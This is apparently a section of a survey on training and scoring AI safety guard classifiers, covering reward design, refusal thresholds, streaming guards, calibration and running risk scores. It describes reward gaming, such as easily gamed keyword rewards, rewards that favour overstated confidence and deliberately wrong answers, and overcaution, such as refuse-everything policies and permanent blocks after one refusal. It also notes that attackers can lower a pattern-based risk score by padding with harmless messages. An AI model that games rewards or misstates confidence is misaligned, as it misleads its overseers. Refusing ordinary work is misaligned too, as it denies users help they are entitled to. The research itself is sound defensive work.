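A reward can also change which errors a guard model makes. The guard model in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* labels a request harmful or harmless and explains why, and the system passes that explanation to the chat model instead of blocking the request. Its developers started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that more supervised data made it over-cautious. Its accuracy rose on harmful requests and fell on harmless ones, so the average hardly changed.

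The developers then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 from a judge model, because an earlier keyword reward had proved easy to game. The judge gave a 1 only if the output contained exactly one valid label, the label was correct and the explanation was consistent with it. The reinforcement learning data included harmless datasets absent from the supervised stage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers as the developers changed this data.

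| Training | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0 | 97.8 | 83.4 |
| GRPO with 1 new dataset | 75.2 | 96.0 | 85.6 |
| GRPO with 7 new datasets | 87.5 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| GRPO with 7 new datasets and balanced categories | 95.1 | 86.0 | 90.5 |

The error rate on harmless requests fell from 31% to 5%, a large practical improvement for ordinary users. The error rate on harmful requests rose from 2% to 14%. That would be a bad tradeoff if the guard were the only protection against serious harm, but it is more tolerable here because the guard's output is only advice to the chat model, which can still refuse.

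Most of the 7.1-point rise in the average came from changes to the data. Balancing the categories added 4.6 points with the training algorithm unchanged. Going from 1 new dataset to 7 added 0.3 points, so it mainly traded one kind of error for the other. The first 2.2 points came when GRPO was introduced, but that step also added a new dataset. When the harmless examples resembled those from the supervised stage, the model earned nearly perfect rewards in training but became less accurate on harmless requests in testing.

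The experiments don't include supervised training on the same new datasets as a comparison. Testing the supervised model with a higher probability threshold for flagging requests would also be useful, since this too reduces false alarms but increases misses. The evaluation method also favours the second stage, because a judge applying nearly the same criteria supplied both the training reward and the test score. WildGuard, which used supervised learning alone, averaged 90.4 on the same test set. Its task was simpler because it didn't require explanations, and some of the test data came from its own benchmark, but its score makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning was necessary to reach 90.5.

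Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *MedGuardBench*. Their guard models take a patient's profile and a proposed prescription, classify the prescription as safe or unsafe, and mark which of 17 risks apply. The dataset has 5,001 synthetic cases, and the 729 test cases involve drugs that don't appear in training. The researchers first trained 12 language models on reasoning traces from a larger model, then trained two separate versions from each resulting model.

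One version used Context Unrolling, a further round of supervised training in which the model learns to write a check of the patient's details, risk by risk, before its verdict. The other used GRPO with a rule-based reward:

$$R = 0.5\,[\text{verdict correct}] + \gamma C + B - \Omega$$

Here $C$ is credit for marking the right risks, and $\gamma$ cuts it to a quarter when the verdict is wrong. $B$ contains small bonuses, including 0.2 for marking all 17 risks as present or absent. The penalty $\Omega$ deducts 1 for calling an unsafe prescription safe, 0.3 for each risk marked without cause, 0.3 for a verdict that contradicts the marked risks, and up to 0.1 for excessive length.

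Under these rules, missing a prescription with two risks scores 3.0 points below a perfect answer, and wrongly flagging a safe prescription for one risk scores 2.3 points below. The reward therefore mildly favours flagging doubtful cases. The table averages the results over the 12 models.

| Training | Verdict accuracy (%) | Unsafe prescriptions caught (%) | Safe prescriptions wrongly flagged (%) |
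|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on reasoning traces | 89.6 | 95.3 | 16.6 |
| Then Context Unrolling | 91.9 | 96.4 | 12.9 |
| Then GRPO | 89.3 | 97.6 | 19.8 |

GRPO caught the most unsafe prescriptions, while Context Unrolling, a supervised method, had the highest accuracy. GRPO's effect also varied widely around its average. It improved accuracy on 8 of the 12 models and reduced it on the other 4, most severely on a small ShieldGemma model whose false-alarm rate rose from 15.4% to 40.1%. A hand-set reward that works for one model can evidently make another flag far too much.

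GRPO helped most clearly on allergies and adverse reactions, where a model has to connect a detail in the profile to a related drug. A reward could be expected to improve this kind of multi-step reasoning. For one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, F1 on this risk rose from 43.7 to 68.7. However, the reward also gave each model a bonus for three risks on which its supervised version was weak. Allergies were among them for almost every model, so the extra weight may explain part of the gain.

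A set of controls on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model shows how much GRPO depended on supervised examples. Sometimes all eight sampled answers to a case earned the same reward and none reached the maximum. Khosravi and colleagues then replaced the worst answer with a correct reference answer from the supervised data. This affected only about 5% of groups, but it made a large difference to the result:

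| Training | Verdict accuracy (%) | Unsafe prescriptions caught (%) | Safe prescriptions wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 87.4 | 98.4 | 24.6 |
| Supervised for one more epoch | 86.3 | 97.9 | 26.3 |
| GRPO without reference answers | 87.0 | 93.1 | 19.7 |
| GRPO with reference answers | 91.5 | 95.5 | 12.9 |
| Context Unrolling | 90.3 | 97.1 | 17.1 |

Without reference answers, GRPO reduced false alarms but missed more unsafe prescriptions, and accuracy didn't improve. The reference answers supplied a correct output where the model's own samples provided no signal, a weakness the $q(1-q)$ gradient predicts. An extra pass over the supervised data didn't help, so the gain came from combining GRPO with the reference answers. These controls cover only one model, so the result may not hold for the other 11.

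The gains also look fragile outside the synthetic test set. On records built from US reports of adverse drug reactions, all three trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged 86% to 93% of the patients whom fixed clinical rules classed as safe. Khosravi and colleagues acknowledge that those rules are noisy, but neither method produced a guard model that could reliably separate safe from unsafe prescriptions for these patients.

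### Reasoning traces and training data

Studies often introduce reasoning traces and reinforcement learning together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Traces can help without any reward. Before any online reinforcement learning, the text-and-image guard model in *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) performed better after supervised training with reasoning than after supervised training without it. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) studied guard models trained only with supervised learning, on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Their safety performance improved quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 examples and levelled off beyond 5,000.

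Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard to judge a conversation against rules that the operator writes, such as a ban on offering discounts. For the full version, they used supervised training on 80,000 examples, a third of them with reasoning traces, and then GRPO on 11,000. To compare training methods on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, they used only DynaBench, their own data about operator rules, with 40,000 examples for supervised training. They measured F1 on unseen rules from DynaBench and on WildGuard's test of ordinary safety categories, which this training data didn't cover.

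| Training | WildGuard test | DynaBench test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Supervised on labels | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| Supervised on labels and reasoning, then GRPO | 68.0 | 75.4 |

Labels alone were enough for the kind of task the model had trained on. Adding reasoning and GRPO together raised the score on the unfamiliar safety test by 14.8 points. How much of that gain came from reinforcement learning is unknown, because no version used reasoning traces without GRPO, and the version with both also trained on 11,000 more examples.

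Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the training method. With the full two-stage method, training on conventional safety data gave 79.6 on the WildGuard test and 33.3 on DynaBench, while training on DynaBench data gave 68.0 and 75.4. An even mixture of the two, with 80,000 supervised examples, gave 74.5 and 71.8. By comparison, adding reasoning and GRPO to label-only training left the DynaBench score almost unchanged.

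Reasoning can worsen a guard model's performance when the task differs from its training data. *GuardReasoner* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter guard model that reasons before its verdict and reports an average F1 of 81.1 on detecting harmful prompts, 3.1 points above the best open rival. When Hoover and colleagues tested that model on conventional safety benchmarks, it averaged 81.5 with reasoning and 75.1 without. On DynaBench, where the rules were unfamiliar to it, it scored 22.0 with reasoning and 51.1 without. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model, which had trained on such rules, scored 73.1 with reasoning and 72.5 without. For a guard model that gives a single verdict, a developer with limited resources should therefore broaden the labelled data before adding reinforcement learning.

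## Scoring each turn: error costs, timing and confidence

A reward for each turn determines how sure of harm a classifier should be before it refuses. In the example conversation, a correct decision earns 1, a false block −1 and a first miss −2. Let $p$ be the probability that the current turn is harmful, given everything the classifier has read. The expected rewards are

$$\text{refuse: } p - (1-p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{allow: } (1-p) - 2p = 1 - 3p$$

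The two are equal at $p = 0.4$, so the classifier earns more reward by refusing when $p$ is above 0.4 and by allowing when it is below. This threshold follows from the rewards in the table but isn't listed there, so a designer who picks rewards by intuition may set it without noticing.

### The threshold behind a reward table

The threshold depends only on what each kind of error loses. On a benign turn, refusing earns 2 points less than allowing. On a harmful turn, allowing earns $1 + m$ points less than refusing, where $m$ is the cost of a miss. The threshold is therefore

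$$p^* = \frac{2}{2 + (1 + m)} = \frac{2}{3+m}$$

A higher cost for misses lowers the threshold, and a rising risk score makes a classifier stricter in the same way. The table shows the threshold for several costs, along with the average reward per turn for a classifier that allows everything.

| Cost of a miss, $m$ | Threshold $p^*$ | Allow all, 1% of turns harmful | Allow all, 10% harmful | Allow all, 50% harmful |
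|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −4.50 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.79 | −1.10 | −9.50 |

A classifier that refuses everything never misses a harmful turn, so its reward doesn't depend on $m$. Its average reward per turn is −0.98 when 1% of turns are harmful, −0.80 at 10% and 0 at 50%. In the example conversation, where three of the four turns are harmful, its total reward is 2 out of a possible 4.

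Refusing everything can score higher than a reasonably good classifier when misses are heavily penalized and harmful turns are common. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful turns and wrongly blocks 10% of benign ones. If half the turns are harmful, it averages 0.6 per turn with a miss penalty of 2, but −0.2 with a penalty of 10. Refusing everything averages 0 in both cases and requires no understanding of the text, so training can easily settle on it. If only 10% of turns are harmful and the miss penalty is 10, the classifier averages 0.6 and refusing everything averages −0.8. Designers should therefore check the share of harmful turns in the training data before setting a high miss penalty.

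That share also affects which messages the classifier learns to treat as 40% likely to be harmful. Suppose half of the training turns are harmful, compared with 1% in live traffic, and that harmful and harmless turns each look the same in both. A kind of message that is harmful 40% of the time in training is then harmful only 0.7% of the time in live traffic. The classifier would still refuse these messages, and more than 99% of those refusals would be false blocks.

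*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward table of this kind for a counselling chatbot. In a high-risk state, such as when a user mentions suicide, switching to crisis intervention earns 4 and failing to switch earns −1. Switching when there is no risk earns −2. A miss therefore loses 5 points compared with switching, even though its listed penalty is smaller than that of a false alarm. If the best ordinary reply to a user at no risk earns 1.8, a false alarm loses 3.8 and the threshold for switching is $3.8/8.8$, or about 0.43.

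The trained system switched to crisis intervention in 80.7% of 938 high-risk samples and in 3.05% of ordinary ones. Its input included the risk level assigned by human annotators, so these figures measure how well it learned to act on a known risk, and 19.3% is a lot to miss under those conditions. The reported precision of 96.4% implies about equal numbers of high-risk and ordinary samples. If 1% of messages were high-risk, the same error rates would make only about 21% of the alarms correct. Zhong and colleagues trained the system with a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, so the result doesn't show how a policy-gradient method would handle the same table. Removing the safety reward raised the share of high-risk cases that the final language model failed to identify from 31% to 64%.

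### When GRPO ignores the cost of a miss

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which removes the overall scale of the rewards, can also remove the designer's error costs. On a single harmful turn, a classifier that can only allow or refuse earns either $+1$ or $-m$. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, work out what happens to a group with two distinct rewards. If a fraction $\rho$ of the samples earned the higher one, the advantages are

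$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

A miss penalized by 20 therefore produces the same update as one penalized by 2. Suppose many training turns look alike to the classifier and a share $p$ of them are harmful. Each harmful turn pushes the classifier toward refusing as strongly as each benign turn pushes it toward allowing, so it ends up refusing when $p$ exceeds 0.5, regardless of the penalties in the table. If GRPO compares whole conversations instead, the returns usually take more than two values, so their relative sizes still have some influence.

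He et al. found this effect in models that answer questions. The user states a required accuracy in the prompt, and the model may answer or abstain. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the required accuracy. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with standard GRPO, it abstained about equally often at every required accuracy. They then trained it without dividing by the group's standard deviation, while still subtracting the group mean. As the required accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the penalty, although 81% is still well short of the 90% that the strictest prompts required.

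Without the division, questions with strict targets can dominate training, since a required accuracy of 0.9 implies a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer. He and colleagues gradually scaled down all the rewards for strict targets together, which leaves the threshold unchanged. A safety classifier that penalizes misses more heavily in some categories of harm could do the same, scaling down the miss penalty, the false-block penalty and the reward for correct decisions together in those categories.

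The same arithmetic applies to escalation. If escalating earns 0, allowing is better than escalating when $1 - 3p > 0$, or $p$ is below 0.33, and refusing is better than escalating when $p$ is above 0.5. The classifier should escalate between those values. The user with a 45% chance of a harmful purpose, who should be refused according to the two-action table, would go to a human reviewer instead. Allowing and refusing both earn −0.2 at $p = 0.4$, so escalating is never the best action if it earns less than −0.2.

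### When to intervene

The classifier has to decide on turn 2 before it has seen turns 3 and 4, whereas an annotator works from the finished conversation. In the earlier example of four suspicious messages, the probability of a harmful purpose starts at 1% and rises with each message to 3%, 8%, 21% and 45%. The classifier should first refuse at the fourth message if the miss cost is 2, or at the third if it is 10. The miss cost therefore also determines when the classifier should refuse, and the classifier will sometimes be penalized for allowing an early turn even though that was the right decision on the evidence it had.

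Rewarding early detection amounts to putting a price on delay. Suppose the next message will reveal the user's intent, and catching a harmful user one turn later costs $d$. Refusing now earns $2p - 1$. Waiting earns $1 - dp$, because a benign user loses nothing and a harmful one is caught late. Refusing now is better when

$$p > \frac{2}{2+d}$$

With $d = 0$ the threshold is 1, so the classifier gains nothing by acting before it is certain. A single reward for the correct verdict at the end of a conversation has this effect. The per-turn table in the example penalizes delay, since allowing a harmful turn earns −2 instead of +1, so $d = 3$ and the threshold is again 0.4. A separate bonus for early detection has the same effect as a larger penalty for misses. If the bonus shrinks by 0.5 each turn, $d$ rises to 3.5 and the threshold falls to 0.36.

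Refusing too early loses more points if a refusal ends the conversation. Take turn 2 of a four-turn conversation, and again suppose that the next message reveals the user's intent. If the user is harmless, refusing earns −1 and forfeits the later turns, while allowing all three remaining turns would have earned 3, so the loss is 4 points instead of 2. If the user is harmful, refusing now earns 1 and refusing one turn later earns $-2 + 1 = -1$, so waiting loses 2 points. The threshold for refusing becomes $4/(4+2)$, or 0.67. A designer who changes what happens after a refusal should expect the classifier to refuse at different times, even if the reward table stays the same.

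### Evidence from streaming guards

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from streaming guards, which check a chat model's response while the model is still writing it. Each token or sentence corresponds to a turn. None of the three guards discussed here learned from rewards, so they show how labels affect timing but not how well a reward for early detection would work.

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a small module attached to a chat model to score the risk at every token from the model's internal activations. Their training data has one label per response. They argue that applying this label only at the last token teaches the module to be right only at the end, which encourages it to trigger late. It also leaves the earlier scores unconstrained, even though a single high score can stop the response.

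Kelp's training loss instead treats the first ten tokens of every response as benign and applies the response's label to the last ten. In between, it penalises changes in the score and, separately, any fall in the risk. This favours a single switch from benign to harmful but doesn't specify where the switch should happen. If the score rises from 0 to 1 without falling, the total change is the same whether the rise comes early or late, so the loss stabilises the score but doesn't penalise delay.

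In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of earlier supervision more directly. SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter model that checks each sentence before the user sees it. They fine-tuned one version on full responses and another on both full and partial responses. For the partial responses, they sampled harmful ones most densely around the sentence where the harm first appeared. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each version caught.

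| Test set | Training data | Within 1 sentence (%) | Within 2 (%) | Within 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard test | Full responses | 53.9 | 61.3 | 70.8 |
| WildGuard test | Full and partial | 83.5 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| StreamSafe | Full responses | 49.9 | 66.9 | 91.3 |
| StreamSafe | Full and partial | 54.6 | 89.8 | 96.3 |

This supports Li and colleagues' argument that supervising only complete responses delays detection. Yu and colleagues say the gain is more than a shift in threshold because it persists at later sentences, but a guard that flags more readily would also catch more at every point. Ruling this out would require false-alarm rates for both versions, which the comparison doesn't include.

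Their comparison with other guards does include false alarms, which they count as the share of safe responses flagged at any point. These are the results on the WildGuard test.

| Guard | Caught within 1 sentence (%) | Within 2 (%) | Within 6 (%) | Safe responses flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5 | 88.7 | 94.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 33.8 | 52.8 | 67.3 | 4.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 11.0 |
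| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.9 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 23.4 | 39.4 | 72.6 | 16.3 |

SentGuard was much faster than Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream at nearly the same false-alarm rate, so a greater readiness to flag responses can't explain its speed. Over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Its false-alarm rate reached 15.2% on one set, which would be hard to accept in a product.

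A guard that checks more often has more chances to raise a false alarm. The responses in Yu and colleagues' latency test averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, checking every chunk would stop 15% of safe responses, and checking every token would stop 80%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same responses, so the true figures would be lower, but a guard that can stop a response at any token still needs an extremely low false-alarm rate per token.

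A high score for early detection can also hide premature stops. If a response eventually becomes harmful, SentGuard's measure counts a flag on the first sentence as a success even when that sentence is innocuous. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked for this by comparing the point where each guard triggered with the first unsafe token, which annotators had marked in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, both trained with token-level supervision, tended to trigger well before the harmful content appeared. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on individual keywords.

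NExT-Guard needs no training on token labels. It takes an existing guard that judges complete responses, uses a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a model's internal activations into more interpretable features) to find features that are more active on unsafe text, and stops the response when their weighted sum crosses a threshold. Its triggers closely followed the human-marked positions. However, Fang and colleagues compared the overall distribution of trigger points, which can match even if a guard is early on some responses and late on others. They also chose responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate.

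A guard can be right to trigger before the first harmful token. If a user asks for instructions to hurt someone and the model begins to comply, the guard has good reason to stop it before the first dangerous detail. How to interpret the streaming results therefore depends on the guard's target. A guard meant to block harmful content should trigger when that content begins, while one meant to detect harmful intent should trigger when the evidence crosses its threshold. A developer rewarding a turn-by-turn classifier needs to choose between these targets before labelling the data. Otherwise, the reward will penalise the classifier for justified early triggers or for waiting sensibly.

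### Rewarding confidence honestly

Some systems also have the classifier output its confidence as a number, because operators want different thresholds and a refusal alone doesn't show whether the probability of harm was 0.45 or 0.99. The policy's action probabilities don't show this either. If the threshold is 0.4 and a turn has a 45% chance of being harmful, the best policy always refuses it, so training pushes the probability of refusing toward 1.

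Some rewards for stated confidence encourage exaggeration. *SecureAI-Guard*, a hobby project on Hugging Face, simulates an assistant that screens a user's texts, emails and web messages for threats. With each decision, the assistant reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The project's documentation gives the reward for a step as

$$R = B\,(0.7 + 0.3c)$$

where $B$ combines scores for security, annoyance to the user, delay and the quality of the written reasoning. Leaving out the small reasoning score, blocking a real threat gives $B = 0.5$ and blocking a harmless message gives $B = -0.55$. If the message is a threat with probability $p$, the expected reward for blocking is

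$$(0.7 + 0.3c)(1.05p - 0.55)$$

This is linear in $c$, so the assistant earns most by reporting a confidence of 1 when $p$ is above 0.52 and 0 when $p$ is below it. At $p = 0.6$, its best choice is to block the message and report complete certainty, although it will be wrong 40% of the time. The documentation defends the design on the grounds that an uncertain correct answer earns more than a certain wrong one. That is true, but it would be true of almost any reward. To judge whether a rule encourages honesty, a designer has to hold the probability fixed and compare what different reports earn.

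A proper scoring rule passes this test, because the expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score is the standard example. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the reward be $-(c-y)^2$. If the event's true probability is $a$, the expected reward is

$$-a(1-c)^2 - (1-a)c^2 = -(c-a)^2 - a(1-a)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, and the first is largest when $c = a$. With $a = 0.6$, reporting 0.6 gives −0.24, 0.5 gives −0.25 and 1 gives −0.40.

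The Brier penalty also measures average performance across the thresholds discussed above. Suppose an operator refuses when $c$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and assigns a loss of $t$ to a false block and $1-t$ to a miss. The average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is $\int_c^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-c)^2/2$ on a harmful turn and $\int_0^c t\,dt = c^2/2$ on a benign one. Both are half the Brier penalty, so a classifier with a low Brier penalty is useful to operators with many different thresholds, while a fixed reward table trains it for only one threshold.

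### Calibration rewards in practice

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a Brier term to train language models that answer questions and state their confidence. They call the method RLCR, and its reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is now 1 for a correct answer. The first term is necessary because the model controls which event it is predicting. With the Brier term alone, it could give a deliberately wrong answer, report a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect score. With both terms, an honest report earns $a - a(1-a) = a^2$ on average, which always rises with the chance of being correct.

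Damani and colleagues show that this works only for scoring rules with bounded penalties. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty is unbounded. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, honestly reported at 50% confidence, would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

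The model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. "Other subjects" is the average over six test sets unlike the training data.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
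| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate supervised confidence model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The supervised confidence model came close but requires running a second large model. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still large, which matters for safety classifiers because attackers look for inputs unlike the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the general point that a reward like the Brier term gives the model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee that training will produce calibrated confidence.

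Other researchers have had trouble making this incentive work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a GRPO run with an RLCR-style reward in which a 14-billion-parameter model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned their runs only lightly, so this isn't strong evidence against the method. A likely cause, based on *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that the model learns only from the confidence values it samples, just as a classifier can't learn from refusals it never tries.

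Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trace the problem to having the model write its confidence as text. In their experiments, models trained with RLCR and a related method used only a handful of confidence values, and correct and incorrect answers often shared the same one. Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the model's vocabulary and uses their relative probability as the confidence. This number varies smoothly with the model's weights, so the trainer can reduce its squared error directly, without sampling. Policy gradients still train the answer and the reasoning.

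CREDO's approach suits a safety classifier especially well. The designer can define the classifier's confidence as the probability that the turn is harmful, and the classifier can't influence that label. It then gains nothing from deliberate errors, so the reward for confidence needs no correctness term and can use the logarithmic score, which is the cross-entropy loss from supervised training. Adding this loss to the example's reward table would leave the 0.4 threshold unchanged, because the loss is the same whether the classifier allows or refuses the turn. An operator who wanted a stricter product could then refuse at 0.2 without retraining, after correcting the probabilities for the share of harmful turns in live traffic.

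## Running risk scores and penalties that grow with past misses

Some deployed systems decide when to intervene using a running risk score, which summarises the risk so far. A designer can also build such a score into the training reward. In the example conversation, it increases the penalty for each further miss.

The score in the example rises with the classifier's own mistakes, which can only be counted with the correct labels. Those labels aren't available in deployment, so a score used there has to rise with evidence about the user instead. Much of the difficulty with compounding penalties comes from this difference.

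### Ways to build a score

The simplest running score is a sum, $s_t = s_{t-1} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is the risk rating of turn $t$. A sum never falls, so a long harmless conversation with a rating of 0.05 per message reaches 1 after 20 messages. A decaying average avoids this by giving old turns less weight:

$$s_t = \alpha s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,x_t$$

A weighted average of per-turn risk ratings can't exceed the highest rating. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that when every turn has the same rating, the average equals that rating however long the attack lasts. If a system blocks users when their average reaches 0.7, a user could send 20 messages rated 0.5 without being blocked.

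Corll's alternative starts with the highest turn rating and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern. It adds further bonuses for mixing attack types and for escalating or repeating a request, then caps the total at 1. Four matching turns rated 0.5 each would score 0.95 before those further bonuses. The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 benign conversations. However, Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from known suspicious sentences, which suits a pattern matcher, and the method caught none of the attacks in two other collections that use innocuous wording. Because the main bonus depends on the share of suspicious turns, an attacker can also lower the score by adding harmless messages.

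Log-odds give a sum a clear meaning. If messages count as independent evidence, Bayes' rule becomes

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \log\frac{P(m_t \mid \text{harmful purpose})}{P(m_t \mid \text{harmless purpose})}$$

where $m_t$ is the message at turn $t$. In the earlier example of four suspicious messages, the starting probability of 1% is a log-odds of −4.60 and each message adds $\log 3 = 1.10$. The total after four messages is −0.20, which is the 45% found before.

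Now suppose ten ordinary messages come first, each 0.8 times as likely from a harmful user as from a harmless one. The final probability drops to 8%. This is correct if the user's purpose never changes, but far too low if a harmless user turned harmful after the tenth message.

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method for detecting a change in a stream of data, handles the second case by never letting the score fall below zero. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply it to conversations:

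$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa)$$

Here $\Lambda_t$ is the log-odds of a model's risk rating at turn $t$, and $\kappa$ is the average of $\Lambda_t$ in benign conversations. The system raises an alarm when the score $G_t$ reaches a threshold. If $\Lambda_t - \kappa$ equalled the log-ratio above, ten ordinary messages would leave the score at 0, and four suspicious messages would raise it to 4.39 whether or not the ordinary messages came first.

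On three sets of multi-turn attacks, SafeDream raised the alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the chat model gave a harmful answer, with false alarms on 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. Five guards that judged each turn separately were late on average. The best rival, which retrains the chat model, had fewer false alarms on all three sets but gave at most 0.55 turns of warning. In Yan and colleagues' ablations, most of the early warning came from a component that simulates how the conversation might continue, while CUSUM mainly suppressed false alarms.

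If the ratings of individual messages don't reflect an attack, no rule for adding them up can detect it. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a CUSUM monitor caught 12% of decomposition attacks because the individual messages looked harmless. It also flagged 15% of clean conversations.

### Scores that trigger interventions

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence that needs no training. One prompted model rates the current message from 1 to 5, another judges whether the conversation shows harmful intent, and a third judges whether the latest reply could help someone do harm. If $R_i$ is the rating at turn $i$, the score is

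$$F_i = R_i + \Big(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\Big)\sqrt{\alpha H_{i-1}^2 + \beta E_{i-1}^2}$$

$H_{i-1}$ and $E_{i-1}$ come from the previous turn's judgements of the conversation and the reply. Each is a positive constant if the judgement was unfavourable and 0 otherwise. THRD answers normally up to a score of 2, answers cautiously up to 3.5 and refuses above that. It adds a further penalty when the score hasn't fallen over three turns.

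Suppose the square root comes to 2.4. A message rated 2, which on its own would get an ordinary answer, then scores $2 + 0.75 \times 2.4 = 3.8$, and THRD refuses it. A message rated 5 scores 5 with or without the history, because the bracketed term is zero.

THRD reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, from 86.7% to 1.6% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without the model that reads the conversation history, the attack succeeded 26.1% of the time. The exact formula mattered much less. The success rate stayed below 2% for all seven versions Ma and colleagues tried, although they tested these against an easier attack. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a model reread the conversation, which took 10 to 17 seconds per turn.

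After its first refusal, THRD refuses everything else in the conversation. Removing this rule raised the attack's success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%. Ma and colleagues measured false refusals on single prompts, so the reported rate could greatly understate how much the rule affects ordinary users. If each turn of a harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of a false refusal, 18% of 20-turn conversations would end in a permanent block. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general use.

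The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, by Mishra and colleagues, combines three signals, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{CRA}_t = 0.35\,D_t + 0.45\,I_t + 0.20\,C_t$$

$D_t$ uses the similarity of text embeddings to measure how far the conversation has moved from the user's opening request. $C_t$ rises when the chat model refuses less often over the last six turns. $I_t$ tracks how much sensitive information the chat model has disclosed about each person or organisation, with larger weights for more confidential facts. A score of 0.45 triggers a warning.

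The disclosure signal grows faster than the number of facts disclosed. For one person whose details all have equal weight, it equals the cube of the share disclosed, so half a profile scores 0.125 and a complete profile scores 1. The cube reflects the idea that facts become more dangerous in combination, which is also the best argument for a compounding penalty.

The combined score was a poor detector. With the default weights, its AUROC was about 0.60 on the first version of the benchmark and 0.52 on a later version with five types of attack. Searching for better weights raised the second figure to 0.78, with 95% of the weight on the refusal trend. Mishra and colleagues recommend the formula only for diagnosis and use a small recurrent network as the detector. The network carries a learned summary from turn to turn. After training only on synthetic attacks, it reached an AUROC of 0.919 on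 attacks written by people, still below the 0.997 of the small Qwen3Guard, which reads the whole transcript. A running score is therefore more useful when the full history is too long to reread or rereading it takes too much compute.

Neither system uses its score as a training penalty. THRD involves no training, and Mishra and colleagues train their network with cross-entropy on labelled conversations.

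### Guardrail Arena

*Guardrail Arena*, a small training environment released on Hugging Face in 2026, includes a running risk score in its reward. An agent reads a user's prompt and the conversation history, then chooses to allow, refuse, modify or escalate. The penalty for missing an attack is twice the penalty for over-blocking, and "dynamic user risk scores compound future penalties for missed attacks".

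The project's page gives no formula for the risk score. It reports results on a scale from 0 to 1 for fixed rules and prompted models:

| Task | Allow everything | Refuse everything | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic threats | 0.375 | 0.353 | 0.986 |
| Decisions that depend on context | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.771 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 0.161 | 0.069 | 0.687 |
| Attacks that adapt to the agent | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.482 |

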